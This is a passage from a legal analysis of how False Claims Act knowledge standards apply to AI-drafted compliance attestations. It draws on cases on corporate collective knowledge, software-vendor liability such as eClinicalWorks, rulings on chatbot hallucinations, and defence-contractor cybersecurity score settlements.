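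Defence lawyers think the Fifth Circuit was wrong. Covington's *An Underused Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026) calls the decision "unsound" and argues that knowledge of materiality is a distinct element in every case. Covington is a law firm with a professional interest in the argument, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning does have a weak spot. It relied on a footnote in *SuperValu* that described scienter as "directed to the falsity of the claims". In that footnote, the Supreme Court was responding to the pharmacies' argument that "information" in the Act meant only facts such as the number of drugs sold, not to a question about materiality.

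Even so, the result seems sensible for most lies, since people who state a plain falsehood to get paid can usually guess that the truth would have been unwelcome. An attestation with 110 parts is a harder case. An officer might know that one control, a visitor register, did not exist, but honestly think that the agency would not care. If the agency did care, the officer would have a defence on Covington's view but not in the Fifth Circuit, because the attestation expressly stated that the company met the control.

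### Science Applications: scraps of innocent knowledge

*SuperValu* explains what a person must believe, but a company is made up of many people. The D.C. Circuit considered whether their knowledge can be added together in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010).

From 1992 the company, known as SAIC, advised the NRC on standards for recycling radioactively contaminated material. It repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest. But it was also working for two contractors on a clean-up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that involved recycling such material. One of its vice-presidents was also an officer of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. SAIC argued that it had reasonably seen no conflict because the Department of Energy, not the NRC, regulated work at Oak Ridge. SAIC's own witnesses conceded that the material would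 come under NRC rules once it was sold.

The trial judge told the jury to combine everything SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury could find that the company had acted knowingly if that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

The D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict under the Act and ordered a new trial. Judge Tatel wrote that the instruction allowed a jury to find that SAIC had lied knowingly even if no single person knew about both the NRC contract and the Oak Ridge work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. He objected to proving scienter from what the Fourth Circuit had called "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have met, which would turn a breakdown in communication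 into fraud, with triple damages.

Under the ruling, a company can still be liable because of an employee's guilty knowledge, even if someone else signed. The court said it would be enough if employees who knew of SAIC's duties to the NRC and of its other clients also knew, or recklessly failed to know, that SAIC was breaking a material requirement. A jury could also infer recklessness or deliberate ignorance from SAIC's "systems and structure". The way a contractor organises itself may therefore be evidence against it if that prevents it from learning facts that make its claims false.

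### Bank of New England: adding the facts together

Twenty-three years earlier, the First Circuit had approved a very similar instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Federal rules required the bank to report any cash transaction above that sum, but it reported none of these until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

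The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide their work into small pieces and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew about every piece.

Pooled knowledge did not convict the bank by itself, however. Prosecutors also had to prove that it had acted willfully, either through an employee who willfully failed to report or through "flagrant organizational indifference". They had strong evidence on this point. One teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". (The jury acquitted that head teller and a colleague of aiding the bank's failures, and convicted the bank.)

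The D.C. Circuit distinguished this case partly because the bank's guilty intent had depended on specific employees. That is not quite right, since the trial judge had told the jury it could rely on organisational indifference instead. The court's better reason was that Congress wrote deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard into the False Claims Act in 1986 to deal with companies that divide up knowledge, so courts do not need to pool employees' knowledge as well.

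The insurer State Farm later asked the Supreme Court to decide when a company "knows" something through its employees' collective knowledge, alleging that the Fifth Circuit's approach conflicted with those of the D.C. and Fourth Circuits. The Court took the case on a different question and did not decide this one.

Suppose that, in the 110-control example, one engineer knows that the company never bought the software one control requires, and another knows that the attestation will list that control as met. The First Circuit's approach would combine the two facts, and the D.C. Circuit's would not. But in both courts' cases, at least one employee knew each fact. If no one opens the log, no employee knows about the 12 flags, so combining employees' knowledge would not reveal them. The company can know of them only if the software's records count as the company's knowledge.

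### Four ways to treat what the tool recorded

The simplest answer is that the tool has no knowledge to attribute to anyone. Courts attribute knowledge to a company by finding it in an employee, and *SuperValu* describes knowledge as awareness and belief. Treating a line in a log as a belief would stretch those words far. This answer is also the existing law, or close to it. The main objection, which Diamantis makes in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, is that companies will become increasingly immune as they hand decisions to algorithms, because the law requires a guilty employee and there will be fewer of them. For example, a contractor that replaced its compliance department with software would no longer have the employees whose knowledge could be used to convict it.

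A second approach treats the log as notice to the company. On this view, the log is a business record like an inspector's letter, which gives the company notice even if nobody opens it, so we don't need to ask what the software knows. The comparison is attractive, and in one respect the log is worse for the company than the scattered facts in *Science Applications*, because the 12 flags are already in one file.

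An officer can have a record without being aware of it. The D.C. Circuit refused to let "loose constructive knowledge" support liability under the Act, and an unread log provides only that kind of knowledge. AI tools also produce far more records than anyone could read. If 12 important flags sit among 40,000 routine lines, comparing them to an unopened letter is not very realistic. A log is better used as evidence of how easily the officer could have checked, or to contradict someone who denies having seen a warning.

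Diamantis would go further and extend the company's mind to its software. He starts from a thesis in the philosophy of mind that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought, so a person's mind can include a rolodex or a calculator. He applies this to the algorithms on which companies increasingly rely. On that view, the contractor could know about the 12 unsupported controls through its tool, much as it would have known through an employee who had the same job. The strength of the proposal is that it treats companies the same whether software or employees do the work, which removes a reason to automate. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) builds on this idea with formal metrics for what a company knows, meant to produce audit records that a court could use.

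Treating the tool's records as part of the company's mind is difficult here because two of them disagree. The log marks 12 controls as unsupported, and the summary lists them as met. If both belong to the company's mind, it is hard to say which one is its belief. A person who wrote both would almost certainly be lying, but with software the omission may come from a summary template or a length limit. Extending the company's mind to these records may therefore establish that it had the information without establishing that it was dishonest or reckless. It would also make a company liable for flags that appeared a second before the officer signed, too late for anyone to act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's tolerance of honest mistakes.

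The remaining approach is to ask what the person who programmed or deployed the software knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a contract dispute. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had known the price was a mistake. The program did only what its code dictated, so the majority examined the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade under such a mistake, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

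This approach keeps the inquiry on people, and a court has shown that it works. It fits a language model less well, because nobody decides in advance what the model will write about control number 57. The programmer is also likely to work for the tool maker, and the tool maker's knowledge is not the signatory's. The approach works better when applied to the person at the contractor who set up the tool. If that person chose a summary format that hides flags, and knew that an officer would sign in reliance on the summary, a court can examine that human decision.

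Under the Act as it stands, American courts will probably combine these approaches by looking for a person with the necessary awareness, using the log as evidence of what that person had seen or suspected, and treating how the company configured the tool as part of its "systems and structure". Counting the software's records as the company's own knowledge would require a new doctrine or statute.

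### Five versions of the signature

On that reading of the law, the 110-control attestation comes out differently depending on what people at the company knew and did:

| What happened | Likely result | Form of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The officer saw the 12 flags | Liable, unless the officer had honestly resolved them | Reckless disregard, perhaps actual knowledge |
| Nobody opened the log | Probably not liable | None, unless someone suspected a problem |
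| The company switched the flags off | Liable if it did so to avoid bad news | Deliberate ignorance |
| The officer checked a sample in good faith | Not liable | None |
| The company knew the error rate and checked nothing | Probably liable, if the rate was more than tiny | Reckless disregard |

An officer who saw the flags did not necessarily know that the attestation was false, because an unsupported control might still exist, but this hardly helps the officer. The common law of fraud, which the Supreme Court used to interpret the Act, also covers people who assert something as fact while conscious that they have "neither knowledge nor belief" about it. An officer who asked the engineers about the 12 controls and received a plausible but wrong answer would be in a much better position.

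If nobody opened the log, no one had actual knowledge, and the D.C. Circuit would not allow a court to create it by pooling what different employees knew. The relator would need to find someone who suspected a problem. It begins to look like deliberate ignorance if the officer knew that earlier drafts had contained flags and asked for only the summary, or if an email advised colleagues not to open the log before the deadline. If the officer did not know the log existed, that is carelessness, which the Act does not punish, although the open question about objective recklessness could change that. The D.C. Circuit has equated reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence", and a jury might find that signing for 110 controls after reading one page meets that standard.

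**The company switched the flags off.** The log contains no warning because someone disabled the feature before the final run. The reason matters. If the tool had produced hundreds of false alarms, turning it off may have been reasonable, especially if staff checked the controls another way. If an earlier run had flagged the same controls and a manager turned the feature off so that the attestation could go out, the company was aware of a substantial risk and took a deliberate step to avoid learning more. The surgical practice in *Montcrief* acted similarly when it adopted a safer billing routine and then dropped it as too slow. The D.C. Circuit's point about companies whose structure prevents them from learning the facts applies most clearly to this variant.

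**The officer checked a sample.** If the officer pulls the evidence for ten controls chosen at random, the chance of missing all 12 unsupported ones is about 30 per cent. With 20 controls, it is about 8 per cent. An honest check can therefore easily miss the unsupported controls, and an officer who made one and found nothing wrong has good grounds for believing the attestation. A sample of ten may be too small, but that is at most negligence. The officer loses this defence by choosing ten controls that were sure to pass, or by finding one without evidence and signing without looking further.

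Suppose the company knew that in past runs the tool wrongly listed one control in 20 as met. Over 110 controls, that means five or six errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole attestation is correct is less than half of one per cent. Even with one error in 100 controls, the chance is only about a third. An officer who knows such a rate and checks nothing is conscious of a substantial risk that "all 110 are met" is false.

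The company's best reply is that human reviewers also make mistakes, and no one calls a contractor reckless for employing them. This argument has some merit if the tool makes one error in 1,000 controls, because the attestation would then be correct about 90 per cent of the time. At one error in 20, the risk would be difficult to justify when a few days of checking would have reduced it. A relator must also show who knew the error rate. If only the purchasing department had seen the test results, the relator has to show that someone there knew the company would rely on the tool without checking its output. A general awareness that AI makes mistakes would probably not be enough, because it gives little reason to think this particular attestation is false.

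### Does the standard reward ignorance?

In the last variant, a standard based on what people believe seems to give contractors an awkward incentive not to test their AI tools. If a contractor tests its tool and learns the error rate, a relator can use that knowledge against it, whereas a competitor that never tests may honestly believe that the tool works.

The usual reply is that Congress anticipated this. A Senate committee wrote in 1986 that the Act's definition of knowledge should cover "ostrich-like" conduct in large corporations, where officers insulate themselves from what subordinates are doing. An English judgment of 1889, which the Supreme Court quoted in *SuperValu*, had already treated a speaker who had "shut his eyes to the facts" as a fraudster. A contractor that declines to test its tool because it fears the result is therefore no safer from liability than one that tests and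 ignores the result. Testing also causes trouble only for companies that then do nothing. A company that finds an error rate of one in 20 and assigns two engineers to check the output has strong evidence of good faith.

Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard both require awareness of a substantial risk, so they cover an officer who suspects a problem and avoids checking, but may not cover one who sincerely believes a vendor's assurances. This gap is probably narrower than it sounds, because jurors do not have to believe an officer who claims never to have suspected that an AI tool might make mistakes. That claim becomes less plausible with each published example of a bad AI draft. An officer who gave the matter no thought also risks liability, since asserting something without believing it is a recognised form of fraud. Officers who did believe the attestation, but for poor reasons,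 still escape liability.

Whether they should escape liability depends on the Act's purpose. The same Senate committee did not want to punish honest mistakes or to impose more than a "limited duty to inquire", and triple damages are a harsh response to misplaced trust. If courts adopted objective recklessness, the Act could cover the worst of these cases, but this would bring it closer to a negligence rule. The government can also sue for breach of contract, which generally requires no proof of knowledge. The appeals court upheld SAIC's liability for breach, although the jury had set the damages at $78.

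## eClinicalWorks: liability of a software maker for other people's certifications

In the 110-control example, an officer who knew nothing of the tool's 12 flags would probably escape liability, but the company that made the tool might not. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim or "causes" one "to be presented", even if the person who submits it is innocent. In 2017 the federal government used that rule against eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company whose health-record software more than 180,000 healthcare providers use.

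### Sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress set up payments for doctors who made "meaningful use" of electronic health records. Judge Marc Treadwell of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia explained the scheme in *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, a 2025 ruling in a later case against the company. To qualify for the payments, doctors had to use certified software and attest that they did. A federal office known as ONC wrote the certification criteria. The developer attested that its product met them, and an approved independent body tested it. The law did not require developers to seek certification, but uncertified software was hard to sell because its users would lose the federal money. The payments later became part of a score that raises or lowers what Medicare pays each doctor, and 25 to 30 per cent of that score depends on certified software.

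Each doctor's attestation therefore depended on the developer's, which few doctors could have checked.

One criterion required the software to retrieve standardised drug codes from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program. The software passed without having the capability being tested. The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of users' actions and, in some situations, did not reliably check for drug interactions.

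The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers kickbacks for promoting its product. No court decided whether the company was liable. Under the settlement, the company and three founders (its chief executive, chief medical officer and chief operating officer) were jointly liable for $154.92 million, so the government could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Brendan Delaney, the New York City software technician who had brought the suit, received about $30 million. For five years the company had to give customers free updates, transfer their data to a competitor free of charge on request, and pay for an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls.

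### When the person who signs is innocent

Gottlieb, Maida and Polacheck (2017), in *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions*, say the central allegation was that eClinicalWorks caused its customers to submit false claims. A doctor's statement that she used properly certified software could be false even if she believed it. The False Claims Act's knowledge requirement applies to the defendant, so liability depends on what the software maker knew.

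The Supreme Court accepted this kind of liability in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). A subcontractor had sold falsely labelled electron tubes to a manufacturer, which put them into radio kits and sent the government 35 invoices. The Court imposed only three penalties on the subcontractor, one for each shipment of tubes, because the subcontractor did not control how many invoices the manufacturer sent. An AI tool maker could use the same argument to reduce its penalties, but not its triple damages.

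### What the court decided in Permenter

eClinicalWorks was still under outside oversight in 2018 when three computer specialists who supported medical practices in Georgia sued it. Alex Permenter, Eric Rodighiero and Chris Wheeler alleged that an intruder could read and change patient records without a username or password. Their case concerned Version 11 of the software, which had received its certificate in December 2017. The government declined to join. eClinicalWorks asked Treadwell to rule in its favour without a trial, and he refused on the certification claim. He decided only that a reasonable jury could find for the relators, not that the company had committed fraud.

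On falsity, the company argued that experts could reasonably disagree about whether its software met the criteria. It cited a case in which a doctor's sincere judgement that a patient was dying did not become false because another doctor disagreed. Treadwell answered that the software criteria were precise enough for a qualified person to check. One of them required software to encrypt any patient data it left on a user's computer, or leave none there. eClinicalWorks admitted that it had designed the program to save unencrypted copies of heart tests. The company also blamed its users, but the criteria assumed that some people would try to get around the controls. Treadwell wrote that blaming users for a weakness in the design "does not exonerate, it inculpates". Passing the official tests was not a complete answer either, because a developer vouches for all the criteria, including the parts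 nobody tests.

The company's only argument on knowledge was that it had tried to comply, and the evidence for this was poor. In November 2017 it certified in writing that Version 11 met the criteria. A month later Quandary Peak, the firm overseeing it, reported that the company did only the minimum testing needed to pass certification, so nobody could tell whether the software met all the criteria. The relators also had evidence that eClinicalWorks had kept a list since 2012 of files that responded without a login, and that an employee had warned in 2016 that some of them revealed credentials. At least some of the files still returned sensitive data in 2021.

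On materiality, federal rules made certified software a condition of the payments, but ONC had left the certificate in place after hearing the allegations. Treadwell did not think this settled the matter. The payments went to innocent doctors, and the Justice Department's view was that Medicare arguably had to keep paying while the certificate stood. The government had also demanded repairs, some of which the company made within 12 hours. And the government had been working from bad information. Relying on the company's figures, Quandary Peak reported that one problem persisted for 1.6 per cent of customers, and later found that the true figure was about 93 per cent. (eClinicalWorks then accused members of the oversight team of ethnic bias, and a confidential settlement replaced the team's leader with someone who testified that he had no training in software security.)

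The company similarly argued that its false statements could not have caused the certification because ONC had not withdrawn the certificate. D'Agostino's case over the Onyx device failed in the First Circuit on similar reasoning. Treadwell rejected the argument, and the difference between the two schemes gives him some support. The FDA reviews a device itself, whereas ONC's certifiers had to accept developers' own attestations on some criteria, which gave false statements more influence.

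The relators lost on a second, much broader theory. They argued that the software broke the security rules under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and so made every bill its users sent to Medicare false. Treadwell found that eClinicalWorks had never attested to full HIPAA compliance to get its certificate. Compliance also depended on how each practice operated, and the relators could not name one that was in breach when it billed Medicare. A software maker can therefore be liable for certifications that rest on its own false statement, but not for everything its customers certify while using its product.

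In *United States ex rel. Permenter v. eClinicalWorks, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, 2026), Treadwell sanctioned the company for the fourth time for withholding evidence, including consultants' work that confirmed some of the relators' allegations. He considered giving the relators a default judgment. He wrote that he would not have hesitated in a $1 million case, but the relators put actual damages at $106.2 million before tripling. The case settled mid-trial that July on confidential terms, without a jury verdict, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over 'widespread, long-running cover-up' in Georgia case* (2026). In September, Treadwell ordered the company's law firms, Skadden and Kirkland & Ellis, to pay $2 million towards ethics teaching in Georgia's law schools.

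### Applying the rule to makers of AI tools

The closest parallel to eClinicalWorks is an AI tool sold as producing compliant filings, which is roughly what Delve, a compliance start-up, sold. Suppose the vendor in the 110-control example advertised that its summaries show every unsupported control. A relator would have to prove that this was false, that the vendor had one of the three forms of knowledge, that the contractor signed a false attestation as a result, and that the falsehood mattered to the agency that paid. The promise must be specific enough to check, as this one is, because a slogan such as "compliance made simple" is too vague to be false. The vendor could object that it spoke only to a customer, whereas eClinicalWorks made its statements to the government's certifier. *Bornstein* is a good answer, since the subcontractor in that case had also dealt only with its customer.

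If the contractor had instead pasted its evidence into a general-purpose chatbot and signed the output, the chatbot's maker would have promised nothing about the 110 controls and probably would not know that the attestation existed. A relator would have to show that someone at the company was aware of a substantial risk of false federal claims and that the company's own conduct caused this one. The HIPAA theory failed partly because flaws in the software did not show that any particular practice had certified something false. The maker could lose this protection by selling federal contractors a compliance version of the same model with specific promises about what it does.

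A maker that knows of a specific defect is at much greater risk. Suppose an engineer at the vendor discovers in March that the tool drops warnings from any summary limited to one page, and the vendor keeps selling it unchanged until September. The relator would have to prove when the vendor learned of the defect, which dated bug reports could show. The relator would also have to prove that the vendor knew customers used the summaries to obtain federal money. That may be harder if the engineer knew about the defect and only the sales staff knew about the customers, because the D.C. Circuit would not combine what they knew. Finally, the relator would have to prove that the defect put a falsehood into a claim the government paid, which would require finding attestations from those six months that listed a missing control as met.

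eClinicalWorks had to disclose known problems when it sought certification. An AI vendor may have no such duty, so it might also argue that it merely kept quiet. But if its manual promises that warnings will appear in the summary, the vendor is making a false statement once it knows that they don't appear there.

### How far the makers' defences hold

A vendor's first defence is likely to be a contract term requiring a person to review the output. The term does not bind the government, which never agreed to it, but it is evidence of what the vendor believed. A vendor that really expected engineers to check every control has a fair argument that it did not expect false claims. The argument is weaker if the vendor advertises that customers can skip the review, or can see from its usage data that customers approve 200-page documents in three minutes. It also fails when the reviewer cannot see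 the error, as when an officer reads the one-page summary, which does not mention the 12 flags.

A vendor can defend itself by blaming the customer's choices when the customer had a choice. The defence is strong if the contractor switched the flags off or uploaded forged evidence. eClinicalWorks tried to play down the unencrypted heart tests, but the relators had evidence that only the company's support staff could change the setting.

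Most AI vendors' best defence is probably their distance from the claim for payment. Because eClinicalWorks's certificate was a condition of payment, one false attestation could affect the claims of every doctor who relied on it. Agencies do not normally pay contractors for using a particular drafting tool, so a relator would have to trace an error through the draft, the review and the signature to a payment, separately for each filing. If agencies began to require contractors to use agency-approved AI tools, the vendors would be in nearly the same position as eClinicalWorks.

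None of these defences would help someone who sets out to commit fraud. Law360's *Healthcare VP Gets 18 Months In $450M Medicare Scheme* reports the sentence of an executive who helped run a scheme that used software to create false prescriptions for orthotic braces.

### Rulings on false AI output in three countries

The nearest court rulings on generative AI concern chatbots and a search engine. In the United States, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output included a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had committed embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had also failed to prove fault. The judge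 noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The court also refused to make developers liable for every hallucination their models produce, as Goldman (2025) points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

Google did worse in a German case over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In January 2026 the overviews linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. In LG München I (2026), a regional court attributed the statements to Google and ordered it not to repeat most of them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026),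 the court reasoned that the overviews used their own wording and made claims found in no source, and that victims would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews as ordinary search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google has said it will appeal.

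In China, a chatbot gave a student the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that the address was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim. The promise did not bind the company, and the student had to prove fault because the court classed generative AI as a service (Liang, *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*). The company had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, 2026). The student had also shown no actual harm (Cai, *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*).

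A court in the same city reached a different result for a more specialised product. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) describes two companies whose AI writing tools produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The court ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan for unfair competition. The companies could hardly blame an unpredictable model, since writing fake recommendations was what the tools did for users.

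Cai sees courts in all three countries increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing hallucinations. Courts do examine how providers manage them, but OpenAI and the Chinese chatbot company both won. The results also differ partly because Walters and the student wanted money, while the publishers wanted an order to stop, which courts can grant under German law without proof of fault.

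Who saw the warning matters most for attestations. Riehl and the student had both read that the chatbot could be wrong. A regulator who receives an AI-drafted safety analysis sees the company's signature but not the warning on the drafter's screen, so the warning gives the regulator no reason to doubt the document. The warning may still help the tool maker show that it took reasonable care.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

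The EU's new Product Liability Directive will let some injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A maker cannot use its contract terms to exclude liability to the injured person, although its instructions and warnings help determine whether the product was defective.

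The Munich publishers could not have claimed under the directive, because it allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A regulator that relied on a false safety analysis could not claim either. But someone hurt by a machine that reached the market on the basis of an AI-drafted attestation might sue the AI tool's maker as well as the machine's manufacturer.

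The manufacturer would be the easier target, since its machine caused the injury. The tool maker could argue that the draft was only information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. The claimant would reply that the defect was in the software that generated the draft. If a court agreed and found that the defect had helped cause the injury, an engineer's carelessness in signing the draft would not reduce what the tool maker owed the claimant.

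## Cybersecurity scores certified by defence contractors

Many real contractors resemble the one with 110 security controls invented for the earlier examples. The Pentagon requires companies that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to adopt the 110 controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171 and to report their progress as a single score. Most contractors calculate this score themselves.

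### How a contractor arrives at its score

The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), filed against Georgia Tech, explains how the score is calculated. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts a fixed value for each control it lacks. The deduction is five points for a control whose absence could expose the whole network, such as protection from malicious code, and three for one whose absence has a narrower effect, such as scanning files as they are downloaded. The deductions add up to 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203. Because the deductions differ in size, a contractor that reports 104 may lack only two controls, each worth three points.

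The contractor needs a system security plan before it can calculate a score. The plan describes a computer system's boundaries and how the system meets each requirement. The contractor then enters a score for each relevant system in a Pentagon database. Since late 2020, contracting officers have not been allowed to award these contracts to a company without a score from the previous three years. Contractors can report a low score without making a false statement, and can include a date for closing the gaps.

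The Pentagon relies heavily on contractors' honesty here. It conceded in 2020 that it could not inspect about 220,000 contractors every three years.

### MORSECORP: 104, then −142

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. On 21 January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In May 2022 it hired a consultant to look for gaps, and on 27 July the consultant told the company that its score was −142, with about 22 per cent of the 110 controls in place. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database for almost 11 more months, then replaced it with 57 on 15 June 2023. Its score reached 110 in May 2024.

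MORSECORP admitted these facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025). It also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for its systems until the day it filed the score of 104, and that for more than four years it used an outside email host without making sure the host met federal security standards. The company agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest, half of it as restitution.

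Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023 (Foley, 2025). The government served a subpoena that March, and the company corrected its score three months later, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The timing suggests that the subpoena prompted the correction, but the company did not admit that.

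MORSECORP did not admit fraud. The agreement does not establish that anyone at the company knew the 104 was wrong in January 2021, and it records the falsity of the invoices only as something the government "contends". A contractor could reach 104 honestly by misreading the requirements, although an error of 246 points would require extensive misreading. An honest mistake is much harder to argue after the consultant's warning, and the disputed invoices continue for another seven months after it.

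Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score. The score was 18 months old when the consultant reported, well within the three-year limit, but the rules require the score from a current assessment. Each invoice is also a new claim, and under *SuperValu* a court asks what the company believed when it submitted that claim. A contractor that learns its score is badly wrong should therefore correct it, tell the agency or stop billing. The settlement sets no deadline for this, but the government evidently considered 11 months too slow.

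### Georgia Tech: a score for a model laboratory

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, which studies cyberattacks, worked for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2020 university staff reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed. The university had hundreds of separate systems, and most labs ran their own.

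According to the complaint, a member of the university's compliance team had written a model security plan for a hypothetical lab that adopted all the university's standard solutions. The team scored this plan. Blake Penn, who led the team and helped file the score, testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious environment". The official who approved each lab's own plan testified that practically every one departed from the model. Rebecca Caravati, who oversaw government contracting, testified that she had warned colleagues that the Pentagon would interpret the 98 as the university's overall score.

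The Astrolavos lab allegedly ran no systematic antivirus protection until December 2021 because the professor in charge refused to install it. The three antivirus controls are worth 13 points, so even a lab that otherwise matched the model would have scored only 85.

If these allegations are true, the evidence of knowledge is strong, because Penn knew how his team had produced the number he filed. A court would not have to pool the knowledge of different employees. Georgia Tech might have replied that the filing disclosed its scope by naming a campus plan and an "enterprise" assessment, but those words suggest a real campus network, which the government said did not exist.

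No court tested the allegations. The complaint quotes sworn testimony, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations. Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the affiliate that signs the university's research contracts, settled in September 2025. The corporation "strictly denies" the allegations in its *Settlement Agreement* with the Department of Justice. The university told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity".

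### Aerojet Rocketdyne: what did the government know?

A contractor accused of hiding gaps in its security may argue that the Pentagon knew about them and paid anyway, which under *Escobar* is strong evidence that the gaps were immaterial. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems for missiles and spacecraft, had good grounds for this defence.

Brian Markus, Aerojet's former senior director for cyber security, sued over contracts that mostly dated from 2014 and 2015, when the Pentagon's rule listed 59 controls and contractors did not yet report scores. He argued that Aerojet had won the contracts by concealing how far it fell short. Under this theory, called promissory fraud, every invoice on a dishonestly obtained contract is a false claim. But Aerojet had told the Pentagon and NASA several times that it did not comply. Officials had acknowledged this, and some were working with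 the company on a waiver.

Aerojet's disclosures were incomplete, however. An outside audit in 2014 found that the company met five of the 59 controls. The table it sent to several agencies listed ten, and it did not explain the difference to the court. An auditing firm had also broken into Aerojet's network within four hours, and there was no evidence that the agencies knew.

The *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2022) left the promissory fraud claim to a jury. The judge found a genuine dispute over whether the agencies had "actual knowledge" of the violations, because the evidence did not show that Aerojet had fully disclosed them. Aerojet also argued that the government had hired other contractors despite knowing they were non-compliant, but the judge declined to speculate about the extent of their non-compliance.

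The government's partial knowledge therefore did not defeat the claim before trial. It might still have persuaded a jury, since an agency that signs a contract after being told that only ten of 59 controls are in place might well have signed if only five were. The four-hour break-in is harder for Aerojet to explain, because the company learned from it how much the missing controls mattered in practice. Aerojet's defence would have been far stronger if it had disclosed the whole audit to the government. The parties settled on the second day of trial, before a jury could decide.

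### What the settlements can prove

| | MORSECORP | Georgia Tech | Aerojet Rocketdyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted or undisputed | Both scores, the dates and the missing controls | None of the allegations | The audit finding of five controls out of 59 |
| Only alleged | That the invoices were knowingly false | That the score was false and staff knew it | That the company deceived the agencies |
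| Payment | $4.6 million plus interest | $875,000 | $9 million |
| Relators' share | $851,000 | $201,250 | $2.61 million |

No court found any of the three liable. A payment without an admission is weak evidence of what happened, since defendants also pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. At trial, Aerojet risked damages that Markus put at about $19 billion, three times everything the government had paid under the contracts. Aerojet argued that the government had lost nothing. The Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* describes the settled claims as "allegations only". The $9 million payment could reflect a weak case, or a strong case in which the government's loss was small.

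These settlements are better evidence of which theories can persuade a contractor to pay. They also indicate who discovers the problem. All four relators worked in their organisation's security team, three of them in senior roles. None of the cases involved AI.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check contractors' security more systematically. Its requirements could appear in new contracts from 10 November 2025, according to Akin Gump's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule*. The check depends on the information a contractor holds:

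- **Level 1** covers basic, non-public contract information. The contractor assesses itself.
- **Level 2** covers the more sensitive "controlled unclassified information" and follows the same NIST standard as the scores. Contractors assess themselves in Phase 1. Phase 2 would have required many of them to hire an accredited outside assessor.
- **Level 3** is for the most sensitive programmes. Government assessors were due to start in November 2027, according to the security vendor TorchSec.

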